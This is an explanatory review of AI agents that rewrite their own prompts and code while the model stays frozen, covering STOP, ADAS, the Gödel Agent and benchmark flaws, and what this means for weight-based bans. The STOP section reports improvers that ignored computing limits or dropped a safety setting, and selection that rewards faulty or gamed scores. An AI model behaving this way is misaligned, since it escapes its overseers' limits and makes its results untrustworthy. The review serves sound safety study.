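# AI agents that rewrite their own code while the model stays fixed, and what they mean for bans on self-improving AI

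## What an agent can change when its model is frozen

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. It sends the model text, runs the commands the model returns, sends back the results, and repeats this until the model signals that it has finished. Since 2023 researchers have built agents that edit parts of themselves, mostly their instructions and program code. Several of these agents score higher on programming and reasoning tests after these edits, although nobody has retrained the language model inside them.

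### Model, scaffold and improver

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and the numbers that determine its behaviour are called weights. During training, the developer runs the model over huge amounts of text, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights so that the outputs improve. After release the weights normally stay the same, and researchers then call the model frozen. A frozen model keeps nothing from the work it does. Text in its input can change its answers, but only while that text remains in the input.

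The scaffold is everything around the model that shapes its work: the prompts (standing instructions), the tools, the memory, the tests that check the work, and the code that determines what happens next. Many papers from 2026 call this a "harness". Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep the older word "scaffold" in their survey of the field, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, to stress that these are the parts one can modify.

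Suppose a coding agent can only view or replace whole files. To correct one line in a two-thousand-line file, the model has to write out all two thousand lines, and a mistake in any of them could break something that used to work. Someone then gives the agent its own source code and the logs of its failed tasks, and asks it for an improvement. The agent writes a new tool that shows a chosen range of lines and replaces one piece of text with another. The model now has to write only the line that changes, so the agent may well fix more bugs even though the model's weights are the same. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-editing agent that made this change to its file editor.

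The agent does two jobs in this example. As the task agent, the model and its scaffold repair the bugs, and researchers report their success rate. As the improver, it proposes changes to the scaffold. These jobs can also be split between two programs, with a fixed, human-written improver producing one task agent after another. When the same code does both jobs, the new editing tool also helps the agent the next time it edits itself. A system is self-referential if it can change its own improver. The Darwin Gödel Machine is only partly self-referential, because its agents rewrite themselves but the human-written outer procedure that archives earlier versions and picks the next one to modify stays fixed.

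### Three routes to a higher score

Ren and colleagues write an agent at time *t* as a pair:

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t)$$

θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold, which consists of prompts *p*, memory *m*, tools 𝒯 and control logic *g*. The agent also has a working state for the current task, such as the conversation so far or a half-finished plan, but it normally discards this when the task ends. Self-improvement here means a lasting change to θ or Σ that results from the agent's own activity. When an agent improves its scaffold, Σ changes and θ stays the same.

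An agent's score can rise without any change to its model or code if it spends more computation on each task, which is called test-time scaling. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two common forms. In parallel sampling, the agent makes *K* independent attempts and submits one of them. In sequential refinement, each attempt starts from a summary of the one before. If a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. The agent still has to identify a successful attempt. If it has the task's own tests, it can keep whichever attempt passes; otherwise the model has to judge its own attempts and may choose a wrong one.

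Rewriting the scaffold is different, at least in principle, because a single search for improvements can benefit every later task. Human engineers have worked this way for years, and the effect on scores can be considerable. In February 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, overhauled the scaffold, test environments and text-length limits it used for a programming benchmark. When it re-ran key models, scores improved significantly, according to the change log on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch made all these changes at once, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the scaffold alone.

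The remaining option is to change the weights by further training. This is usually slower and more expensive, and it alters the model's behaviour in every context. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as typically faster, easier to reverse and more dependent on context.

In practice the routes overlap. Among other changes to its own workflow, the Darwin Gödel Machine added code to make several attempts at a task and call a model to pick the best, which is test-time scaling written into the scaffold. An agent with a rewritten scaffold may therefore score higher because its new code is better designed, or merely because that code uses more compute on every task. The score alone is not enough to tell which.

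A weight-based rule is a law, treaty clause or policy that applies when someone trains a model or changes its weights. An agent that rewrites only Σ does neither, so how much such a rule would miss depends on how large and wide-ranging the gains from Σ alone can be.

### From proof to tests

The idea of a machine that improves itself is much older than language models. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". He gave no procedure for it, and in particular did not explain how a machine would tell a good redesign from a bad one.

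Early self-modifying programs relied on people to judge which changes to keep. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO could modify its own problem-solving rules, but its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the results and removed the unproductive changes by hand.

The strictest answer on record came from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, on condition that it first proves that the rewrite helps. "Helps" has an exact meaning here. The machine's goal is to maximise its expected future reward,

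$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

where *s* is the state of the machine, *Env* the state of its surroundings, *r*(τ) the reward at time τ, *T* the end of the machine's life, and μ a probability distribution over how the surroundings respond. The starting program contains an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, whatever is known about the environment, and the starting program itself. The searcher generates pairs, each made of a candidate rewrite and a proof. It carries out a rewrite only when the proof establishes that rewriting now yields higher expected utility than leaving the program alone.

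The proof must show that the rewrite is better than leaving the program alone, even though the unmodified program would keep searching and might find something better later. Schmidhuber concludes that every accepted rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function, and that the machine cannot get stuck on a local improvement. A rewrite can change any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

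Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine must ignore some helpful rewrites because it cannot prove that they help. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so some helpful rewrites will have no such proof, however much computing power the machine has. A realistic machine must also ignore rewrites whose proofs exceed its time and memory.

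For agents built on language models, the obstacle comes earlier, because a proof would need axioms from which to deduce how a model with billions of weights will respond to a tool it has never used. Zhang and colleagues consider such a proof impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions about the system. They give the example of a test-running tool, which seems obviously useful to a coding agent but may confuse it if the tool was tuned for a different setup. They instead make the change, run the new version on a benchmark and look at the score. They compare this with biological evolution, in which mutations are not checked in advance.

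Replacing proof with benchmark tests makes self-modification feasible but gives up the guarantee. Schmidhuber's proof covers all future reward, including the consequences of later rewrites, whereas a benchmark score is a noisy measurement on a finite set of tasks. Testing also takes many runs. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, call the usual pattern "evaluate-and-select". Testing *M* candidates on *N* tasks takes *M* × *N* runs, so 80 candidates on 60 tasks need 4,800. They also warn that repeated selection on the same tasks may favour changes that help with little else. Their own system uses no task scores during the search. It checks only that each new version is valid and runs, and the model combines compatible changes by reading the code. On 60 tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, it raised the starting agent's score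 from 60.0 to 85.6 percent, close to the 86.7 percent that the Darwin Gödel Machine reached in the same comparison. An agent can therefore search for improvements without benchmark scores, although the researchers still used a benchmark to show that the search worked.

### The benchmarks and their present standing

Three benchmarks recur in this research. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the agent a real bug report or feature request and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests then check that the agent's change solves the problem and breaks nothing else. Polyglot, described in Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, has 225 difficult exercises in six programming languages. Its standard rules let the model see the test results from its first attempt and try again, but Zhang and colleagues allowed only one attempt, so their scores are not directly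 comparable with those on the public leaderboard.

Terminal-Bench tests work done through a text command line, such as configuring a system or training a small model. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks. Each consists of a written instruction, an isolated computing environment, a set of tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). Version 2.1 keeps the 89 tasks and repairs 28 of them.

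OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, engineers audited 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of them. One set of tests required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned, which caused many correct solutions to fail. The second reason was contamination, since every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks, which means its training data had included them.

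The 59.4 percent applies to a selection of hard cases. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the 500, and the problems outside that selection were not audited. Even so, Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later OpenAI audit, estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken.

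Terminal-Bench, by contrast, is becoming too easy for models. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, no task in that version remains unsolved, and the best entry, from September 2026, scored 87.4 percent. The maintainers have since moved to version 4.0 and now revise the task set continuously.

When the same frozen model runs before and after a scaffold change, any solutions in its training data were there both times, so contamination does not by itself explain a higher score. It can still distort the comparison, for instance if the new scaffold leads the model to reproduce memorized fixes more reliably. Faulty tests are a more direct worry for self-improving agents, because a search that selects changes by test results will also select changes that pass only because a test is faulty.

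### What to ask of a reported gain

A claim that an agent has improved itself can mean several things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others. Four questions distinguish these meanings.

1. Did the score rise? This needs the same model before and after, and enough tasks and repeated runs to rule out luck.

2. Did the improver itself get better? Good's argument depends on this, since an explosion requires each generation to be better at designing the next. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent which scores higher on coding tasks is also better at modifying itself, because modifying itself is a coding task. The assumption is reasonable but needs its own test, such as giving an early and a late version the same agent to improve and comparing the results.

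3. Does the gain hold on new tasks? The search tasks are those whose scores guide the changes. Held-out tasks play no part in the search and serve only to test the result. Wang and colleagues object that earlier studies of automatic scaffold search reported their final scores on the same benchmarks that had guided the search.

4. Would the same computation, spent on retries, have done as well? Answering this takes a matched budget, meaning that each method gets the same feedback and the same amount of computation. An agent that has tested dozens of versions of itself has had a great many attempts at the search tasks, and the fair rival is the original agent with as many attempts of its own.

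## The Self-Taught Optimizer: experiments on small algorithmic tasks

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, is an early and very small self-referential system. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) describe a short Python program that prompts a language model to improve other programs, which they then ran on its own code. Their main experiments used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, on puzzles that a computer can score in seconds. *Dalek* (2026), which describes a later agent system, calls STOP a "minimal form" of the self-improvement loop.

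### The seed improver and the recursion

A task in STOP consists of a program *s*, which usually solves some problem badly, and a utility *u*, which scores programs. For a puzzle with yes-or-no answers, the utility might run the program on 20 examples and return the share of correct answers. An improver *I* takes both, calls the language model *L*, and returns a new program:

$$s' = I(u, s, L)$$

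The researchers wrote the first improver, the seed, by hand. Its prompt describes the model as an expert programmer, includes the current program and the source code of the utility, and asks for a creative and non-trivial improvement. The seed sends this prompt several times in one batch, scores every program that comes back, and returns the best one, without using the results to try a second round.

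A good improver is one whose programs score well. Zelikman and colleagues measure this with a "meta-utility", the average score over a collection *D* of tasks:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(u,s) \in D} u\big(I(u, s, L)\big)$$

The meta-utility is itself a way of scoring programs, since an improver is a program. Improving the improver is therefore a task like any other, and the improver can work on it:

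$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

Here *I*₀ is the seed and *I*ₜ is the improver after *t* rounds.

In the first round, the seed takes its own source code as input instead of a puzzle-solving program. GPT-4 reads that code and writes several new versions. To score a version, the computer runs it on the puzzle task. The version calls GPT-4 for puzzle-solving programs and picks one, and that program's accuracy counts towards the version's score. The version with the highest average score becomes *I*₁. In the second round, *I*₁ runs on its own code, so if it searches better than the seed, the search for *I*₂ benefits.

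This nesting requires many model calls. One version of the meta-utility in the paper's appendix allows 25 scorings per round. Each scoring runs a candidate five times, with up to 25 model responses per run, for a maximum of 3,125 responses per round. In practice, a round took about 3,000 GPT-4 calls.

When GPT-4 rewrites the improver, its prompt contains the improver's code, with placeholders for the task, and a description of the score as an average over some set of tasks. The prompt does not include the puzzle, so GPT-4 cannot tailor the improver to it, although the selection step can still favour a version that happens to suit the puzzle.

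The paper also contains a mathematical guarantee about new tasks. Suppose the *n* tasks in *D* are independent samples from some larger population of tasks, and all scores lie between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured average of every improver of up to *l* characters lies within

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(l \ln|\Sigma| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}$$

of its true average over that population, where |Σ| is the number of characters in the alphabet. For an improver of 2,000 characters and an alphabet of 100, bringing ε down to 0.1 takes more than 900,000 tasks. STOP used five copies of a single task, so the guarantee has no practical force here and only experiments can show whether an improver works elsewhere.

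### Results on learning parity with noise

The main experiment used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. The program receives strings of ten zeros and ones. Each instance has a hidden subset of the ten positions, and each string is labeled by whether those hidden positions contain an odd or even number of ones. A few of the labels are wrong. The program must then label new strings, and guessing would get about half of them right. Computer scientists conjecture that the problem is intractable for long strings, but ten positions have only 1,024 subsets, so a program can check them all.

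Zelikman and colleagues ran STOP five times with GPT-4 and tested the improvers on 50 instances not used in the search. The seed scored about 61 percent, and the average over the five runs rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement. An individual run could still get worse from one round to the next, partly because GPT-4's answers vary and partly because an improver that writes good puzzle programs may be bad at rewriting itself. In 2023 they described the average as rising "monotonically", but later changed the word to "consistently".

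The later version of the paper adds two baselines, each averaged over ten runs. The first, called chain-of-thought, asks for a single improvement without using the score. It reached 57.7 percent (± 3.0) when its programs ran without errors and 49.6 percent (± 3.5) with the errors included. The second, a greedy improver, makes as many model calls as it is allowed, keeps the best program and starts again from there. It reached 64.2 percent (± 0.9), about three points above the seed, without any self-modification.

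The greedy baseline partially controls for test-time scaling, because it lets a simple hand-written improver use its whole budget on the puzzle. But the budgets are unequal, since STOP also used thousands of calls per round to design its improver. Zelikman and colleagues regard those calls as a one-time effort justified by the improver's use on many later tasks. This holds only if the finished improver is useful for tasks other than the one that guided the search.

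### Transfer to five other tasks

To test this, the researchers took one of the better improvers, from the fourth round of a parity run, and applied it unchanged to five new tasks. String grid distance is a text-manipulation problem from a programming competition. The quadratic assignment task is to place facilities at locations to keep costs low while respecting preferences set for the facilities. 3SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, each on three variables. Maxcut involves splitting a network into two groups so that the connections between them have as much total weight as possible. The last task is the parity puzzle without wrong labels.

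| Task | Starting program | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Maxcut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The improved version beat the seed on every task, by 54 points on 3SAT but by only 1.5 on quadratic assignment. These results are for a single improver. The researchers chose it because it had done well, and they give no error margins. Like the original task, all five involve short programs that can be scored quickly and automatically.

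The improver's code suggests that some of the gain came from making more attempts. The seed sends GPT-4 one batch of requests, whereas the selected improver sends three, each at a different "temperature", the setting that controls how random the model's answers are. The selected improver therefore has roughly three times as many programs to choose from, which is a form of test-time scaling. The researchers did not report a greedy baseline on these tasks, so the share of the gain due to extra attempts is unknown. The code also includes a step that adjusts the temperatures according to the scores, but it has no effect on the requests because Python fixes the list of temperatures when the loop begins.

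### The strategies GPT-4 proposed

GPT-4 mostly proposed established search methods, adapted to work with a language model. The most common was beam search, which keeps the several best programs found so far and has the model develop each one further.

GPT-4 also often proposed genetic algorithms, which create new programs by combining and mutating old ones. Many of these were very unlikely to work, because they changed characters at random or joined the first half of one program to the second half of another. The more sensible ones had the language model do the combining and mutating. One of the local searches failed for a similar reason. It swapped round brackets for square ones, which either broke the code or made no meaningful difference.

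Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse program to escape a dead end, and does so less often as the search goes on. Another proposal split a program into its functions and improved them one at a time. This can help because finding a good version of each function separately is much more likely than getting them all right in a single attempt. GPT-4 turned all these ideas into code, but the selection step did not keep all of them.

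The training data for this version of GPT-4 ended in September 2021, so it cannot have copied Tree of Thoughts, a scaffold from 2023 that resembles the beam search. Zelikman and colleagues are cautious about calling the proposals original, because the underlying methods are old and the researchers had no access to the training data. They claim novelty for the automatic search and for using it to apply these methods to a scaffold that rewrites itself.

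Changes accumulated over one run of ten rounds. The first change lowered the temperature as the improver used up its calls. The second made the improver stop early when progress stalled, and varied the number of requests per call. The code did not begin to alternate at random between cautious and adventurous requests until the seventh round, and the eighth round added a counter to track which kind was working better.

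### Weaker models and a faulty score

The same procedure made results worse on average with two weaker models. With GPT-3.5, OpenAI's smaller model of the time, only three of 25 STOP runs gained 3 percent or more. The model's ideas were mostly reasonable, but its code was often too simple or wrong. Some versions of the improver replaced pieces of text at random in a small share of lines. This often left a short puzzle program working but broke the improver's own, longer code. In other runs, the search settled on an improver that returned its input unchanged, which stopped further progress.

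GPT-3.5 had started ahead, scoring 65 percent with the seed improver to GPT-4's 61 percent. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-4's more ambitious puzzle programs, which ran out of time more often. One program trained a neural network for a thousand passes over the data. GPT-4's advantage therefore came from rewriting the improver.

Mixtral, an open-weight model, did poorly on the puzzle but declined more slowly than GPT-3.5. Most of its changes were small and harmless, such as rewording the prompt or improving the documentation. Three models are too few to show how the gain depends on the model's ability, which later studies test more fully. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) treats STOP as an example where the frozen model limits the gain.

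An early version of the parity experiment also produced an "accuracy" of more than 1,000 percent. The utility counted how many predictions equalled the correct labels and divided by the number of test strings, which works only if the predictions and labels have the same shape. Some generated code returned predictions in a different shape, which did not raise an error. If 20 predictions arrive as a column instead of a row, for example, the software compares each one with all 20 labels. About 200 of the 400 comparisons match by chance, and dividing by 20 gives 10, or 1,000 percent.

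A person sees at once that this number is impossible, but STOP's selection step would keep the program that produced it. Later systems can have less obvious versions of the problem. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points to cases in which the score that decides whether to keep a change rises while correctness on an outside measure falls. STOP also selected improvers that ignored computing limits when the researchers did not strictly enforce those limits, because these improvers scored better. In a separate test, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 dropped a safety setting in fewer than 1 percent of the improvers they generated.

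### Whether STOP is recursive self-improvement

Zelikman and colleagues state that STOP is "not full recursive self-improvement", because the language model never changes. A ban that defined self-improvement by changes to weights would not cover STOP for the same reason. According to *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), researchers working on software agents now use the term more loosely, applying it to loops that improve something outside a frozen model.

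Older definitions of recursive self-improvement do not depend on whether a model's weights change. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, requires that a system get "better at getting better", with each version better than the original at optimising its successors. He expects such a system to escape diminishing returns, and he does not count gains that come only from more memory or processing power. He leaves open whether some parts of the system may have to stay unchanged, so a frozen component does not by itself decide whether a system meets his definition.

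STOP does meet a weaker condition. The defining question in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a retained change affects how the next improvement is made. In STOP it does, because *I*₁ searches for *I*₂. But the standard of success never changes. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call improvement against a fixed external evaluator "bounded self-refinement" and reserve the open-ended kind for systems without such an evaluator. By that test STOP is bounded, even though it rewrites its own improver.

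The evidence is mostly against STOP meeting Yampolskiy's stricter requirement. Zelikman and colleagues observed that the changes appeared to become smaller and less creative over the rounds. Later changes tended to keep the central idea and add refinements such as caching, although the ten-round run above was a partial exception. Yampolskiy describes the same pattern in a program that speeds up other programs. When applied to itself, it might gain 20 percent the first time, 3 percent the second, and soon nothing. Zelikman and colleagues also did not believe that STOP's scaffolds were better than those that experts build by hand.

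They also never measured directly whether the improver became better at improving improvers. The meta-utility scores an improver only on ordinary tasks, and they remark that it is hard to define the other skill without going in a circle. Their appendix offers a way out, using a "maximizer" *M*, which is an improver that needs no starting program:

$$u^{\lambda}(M) = \begin{cases} \tilde{u}(M) & \text{with probability } \lambda \\ u^{\lambda}\big(M(u^{\lambda})\big) & \text{with probability } 1-\lambda \end{cases}$$

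With probability λ, *M* receives its average score ũ on ordinary tasks. Otherwise *M* first produces a successor, and the same rule applies to the successor. A program can thus score highly by producing good successors, even several generations later. This measure takes more computation to evaluate, and the experiments used the simpler meta-utility.

The rising parity scores do not show that the improver became better at improving programs, because they would also rise if the original seed had made every revision. A direct test would run STOP twice, once as designed and once with the seed doing the rewriting in every round, so that *I*ₜ = *I*₀(û, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*). If the first run scored higher for the same number of model calls, the improver would have become better at improving programs. Zelikman and colleagues did not report this comparison.

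## Automated agent design and the Gödel Agent: experiments on reasoning tests

STOP's improver rewrote its own code, and the rewritten version produced better programs than the seed improver did on a small set of tasks. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) kept the improver fixed and had it write one task agent after another. In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) let the improver rewrite its own code as well. Both groups used the same four reasoning tests and the same OpenAI models, so their results can be roughly compared.

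### Meta Agent Search

Hu and colleagues proposed "automated design of agentic systems", or ADAS, as the name of a research field, but later papers often use it for the algorithm they tested, Meta Agent Search. Most earlier methods searched only for better prompts. Meta Agent Search searches for whole programs, since Python code can express any combination of prompts, tools and workflow. This freedom also makes good designs harder to find. In tests reported in *ADIAS* (2026), a later system that could change all of its code had a higher ceiling than more restricted systems but did not consistently beat them.

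To keep the programs short, the researchers supplied a framework of fewer than 100 lines that handles the calls to the language model. The improver writes only one function, called "forward", which takes a question and returns an answer. A simple forward function might ask the model for an answer, ask it to act as a critic and find faults, and then ask for a corrected answer.

The search starts from an archive of hand-built agents and repeats these steps:

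1. The improver reads the framework code, a description of the test, and the code and score of every agent in the archive. The prompt asks for an "interestingly new" agent.
2. It explains its idea in words, gives the agent a name and writes the forward function.
3. It reviews the proposal twice. In the first review it compares the design with the archive, looks for bugs, and may switch to another idea if this one is not new enough. In the second it checks the code against a list of common mistakes that the researchers wrote.
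4. The new agent attempts the search tasks. If it crashes, the improver reads the error message and tries to repair the code, up to five times.
5. The agent goes into the archive with its score, even if the score is low, and the next round begins.

The improver ran on GPT-4o, while the task agents ran on GPT-3.5 to save money. A stronger model therefore designed scaffolds for a weaker one, and some of the gain may come from what GPT-4o put into the prompts. The improver's own code never changed. Hu and colleagues pointed out that the improver is itself an agent and could be improved in the same way, but left this for future work.

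### An agent for grid puzzles

One experiment used ARC, a set of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one colored grid into another. The solver sees a few examples and must apply the rule to a new grid. Hu and colleagues chose easy puzzles with grids of at most five by five cells, and used 20 puzzles for the search and 60 for the final test. The agents had to write a program that carries out the rule.

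After 25 rounds, the best design was one the improver had named "Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent". It asks GPT-3.5 for five candidate programs and keeps those that solve at least one example. For each remaining program, it asks for comments like those a human reviewer might make, then for comments from three "experts" on efficiency, readability and simplicity. It revises each program three times, picks the three that solve the most examples, and has the model write a final program after reading them.

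The parts of this design appeared in different rounds. In round 3 the improver wrote an agent that generated several answers, refined them and combined the best. It introduced varied feedback in round 5, expert reviewers in round 11 and simulated human comments in round 12. The agents that introduced these kinds of feedback did not score well at first, so Hu and colleagues consider it useful to keep weak designs in the archive.

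The agent solved 13.7 percent of the test puzzles, compared with 8.0 percent for the best hand-built agent. But it can make 41 model calls on one puzzle: five for the first programs, seven for each of the five candidates, and one for the final answer. The simplest hand-built agent makes one call, so at least some of the gain may come from test-time scaling.

The feedback step also has a bug. To remove repetition, the code splits all the reviewers' comments into single words, discards duplicates and joins the rest in arbitrary order, so the model gets a jumble of words instead of advice. Since the agent won anyway, its score is poor evidence that expert feedback helps.

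### Gains on reading and mathematics, and transfer

For the other experiments, the researchers ran a separate search of 30 rounds on each of four tests. DROP asks questions about a passage of text and gives some credit for partly correct answers. MGSM has school mathematics problems in several languages. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Most searches used 128 questions, with another 800 held out. GPQA is smaller, with 32 questions used for the search and 166 held out.

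On the held-out questions, the best agents from the search scored 79.4 on DROP and 53.4 percent on MGSM. The best of seven hand-built agents scored 65.8 and 39.0. A method that rewrites only prompts scored 69.1 and 30.6, so being able to change the program helped considerably on these two tests. The gains on MMLU and GPQA were only 3.7 and 3.0 points, with margins of error of about three points on each score. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 did not know enough to answer those questions. Without an outside source, a scaffold that can catch arithmetic errors still cannot supply facts the model never learned.

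They then ran the three best MGSM agents unchanged on other tests. On GSM8K, another set of school mathematics problems, the best of them scored 69.5 percent, against 43.6 for the best hand-built agent. On GSM-Hard, a harder set, the scores were 31.2 and 18.0. The advantage shrank on tests less like MGSM. The best transferred agent beat the hand-built ones by six points on DROP and by about one on MMLU, but scored slightly lower than the best of them on GPQA.

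The ARC designs also worked with other models. With GPT-4o, the best of three transferred agents solved 37.0 percent of the puzzles, and the best hand-built agent solved 23.0 percent. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best transferred agent solved 48.3 percent and the best hand-built agent 39.3 percent, but the other two transferred agents did about as well as the hand-built one, at 38.7 and 39.7 percent. The researchers had picked these three agents by their GPT-3.5 scores on the same 60 test puzzles, which probably inflates their results a little. The choice of model mattered more than the scaffold here. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 25.3 percent with the simplest prompt, nearly twice as many as the best invented agent solved with GPT-3.5.

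### Whether earlier designs help the improver

In one variation, Hu and colleagues started with an empty archive. Scores fell on three of the tests but rose on MGSM, from 53.4 to 67.5 percent. The researchers suggest that the hand-built examples had narrowed the search. If so, showing the improver more designs does not always help.

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) tested this in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* by varying only what the improver could see, while keeping the models, tests and number of rounds the same. In the "cumulative" version, as in the original algorithm, it saw every earlier design. In the "parallel" version it saw only the seven starting agents, so it could not learn from its earlier attempts. In the "evolutionary" version it saw the seven agents with the highest scores so far. The table gives the held-out score, averaged over three runs, for the agent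 that did best on the search tasks.

| Test | Best starting agent | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The original method had the lowest average of the three, below even the version that made no use of its earlier work. Its gain on MGSM was about 3 points, compared with 14 in the first paper. The test samples differ and there were only three runs, but the gap suggests that the result of a single search depends a good deal on luck.

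El and colleagues conclude that selecting good "parents" leads to further improvement. Their evidence is stronger on the search tasks than on the held-out ones, where the evolutionary version beat the parallel one on two tests and lost on the other two. On MMLU, the evolutionary version's best agent scored 76.6 percent on the search questions but only 65.8 percent on the held-out ones. The search questions may have been easier, but an agent chosen as the best of dozens also tends to have been lucky on the questions used to choose it.

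The parallel result casts some doubt on the idea that improvements accumulate. In the parallel version, each round is an independent attempt at designing an agent, and the researchers keep the best one. This works like parallel sampling, but with scaffolds instead of answers.

### How varied the designs are

A search could still be worthwhile if it produced specialists, with one agent that solves the algebra problems and another that handles the geometry. A system could then send each question to the right agent. To see whether this happens, El and colleagues recorded which search questions each agent got right, as a list of ones and zeros *s*, and compared every pair of agents by cosine similarity:

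$$\cos(s_i, s_j) = \frac{s_i \cdot s_j}{\lVert s_i \rVert \, \lVert s_j \rVert}$$

The value is 1 if both agents solve exactly the same questions and 0 if they have none in common. The agents were rather similar, especially in the evolutionary version. The researchers acknowledge that the measure is biased, because it rates good agents as similar even when they work differently. Two agents that each solve 80 percent of the questions will have a similarity of about 0.8 even if their successes are unrelated, while two that each solve 50 percent will have a similarity of about 0.5. The researchers saw similar trends when they instead counted the questions on which two agents differ.

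They also counted the questions that at least one of the 90 agents from three runs had solved. On MGSM this was 89 to 95 percent, depending on the version, although the best single agents solved only about half of the problems. A system that combines agents might do better than any single one, but it would need a way to tell which answer is right. The equally high figures for MMLU and GPQA mean little, because if 90 agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would almost always be right.

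### When a search repays its cost

According to Hu and colleagues, one search cost about $500 on ARC and $300 on each of the other tests, mostly for running the candidate agents. The search requires paid access to a model but no specialised hardware. The agents it produces tend to cost more per question than the hand-built ones because they make more model calls.

El and colleagues asked how many questions an agent must answer before the search pays for itself. Suppose that the search costs *C*₀, that the new agent costs *c* per question and that it answers a share *a* correctly. After *n* questions, each correct answer has cost (*C*₀ + *nc*) / *na*. For a hand-built agent with cost *c*ₕ and accuracy *a*ₕ, each correct answer costs *c*ₕ / *a*ₕ. The two are equal at

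$$n^* = \frac{C_0}{a\,\dfrac{c_h}{a_h} - c}$$

If the denominator is zero or negative, the search never pays for itself, however many questions the agent answers. This happens, for example, when the agent is right 10 percent more often but costs twice as much per question.

In their experiments, only the parallel version broke even, at about 15,000 questions on DROP and MMLU. No version broke even on MGSM or GPQA. This calculation treats a wrong answer only as wasted money. A user who cannot tell wrong answers from right ones, or for whom a mistake is expensive, might well pay more for higher accuracy.

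Newer models have not changed these results much. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran Meta Agent Search with GPT-5, among other models, and compared it with a simple vote, which asks the model five times and takes the most common answer. On GPQA, the vote scored 87.4 percent for $46, while the agents from the search scored 85.2 percent for $832, including the cost of the search. On BrowseComp-Plus, which asks an agent to find answers in a large collection of documents, the vote scored 83.9 percent and the agents 67.6 percent. The agents scored higher only on a set of very hard mathematics problems, by less than a percentage point.

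The comparison is somewhat biased towards voting, because the researchers shortened most of the GPT-5 searches to save money and reported the best score they had observed for the vote. The GPQA search did run for the full 30 rounds, but its scores often peaked early and then fell. When Jwalapuram and colleagues sorted the GPQA designs by their components, they found that the main component that helped was voting over repeated answers. The search had therefore largely rediscovered voting, which had outperformed it.

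### How the Gödel Agent rewrites itself

Yin and colleagues use two formulas to show how their system differs from one like ADAS. With a fixed improver *I*, the task agent π changes according to its score *r*:

$$\pi_{t+1} = I(\pi_t, r_t)$$

In the Gödel Agent the improver changes too, guided by a written goal *g*:

$$\pi_{t+1}, I_{t+1} = I_t(\pi_t, I_t, r_t, g)$$

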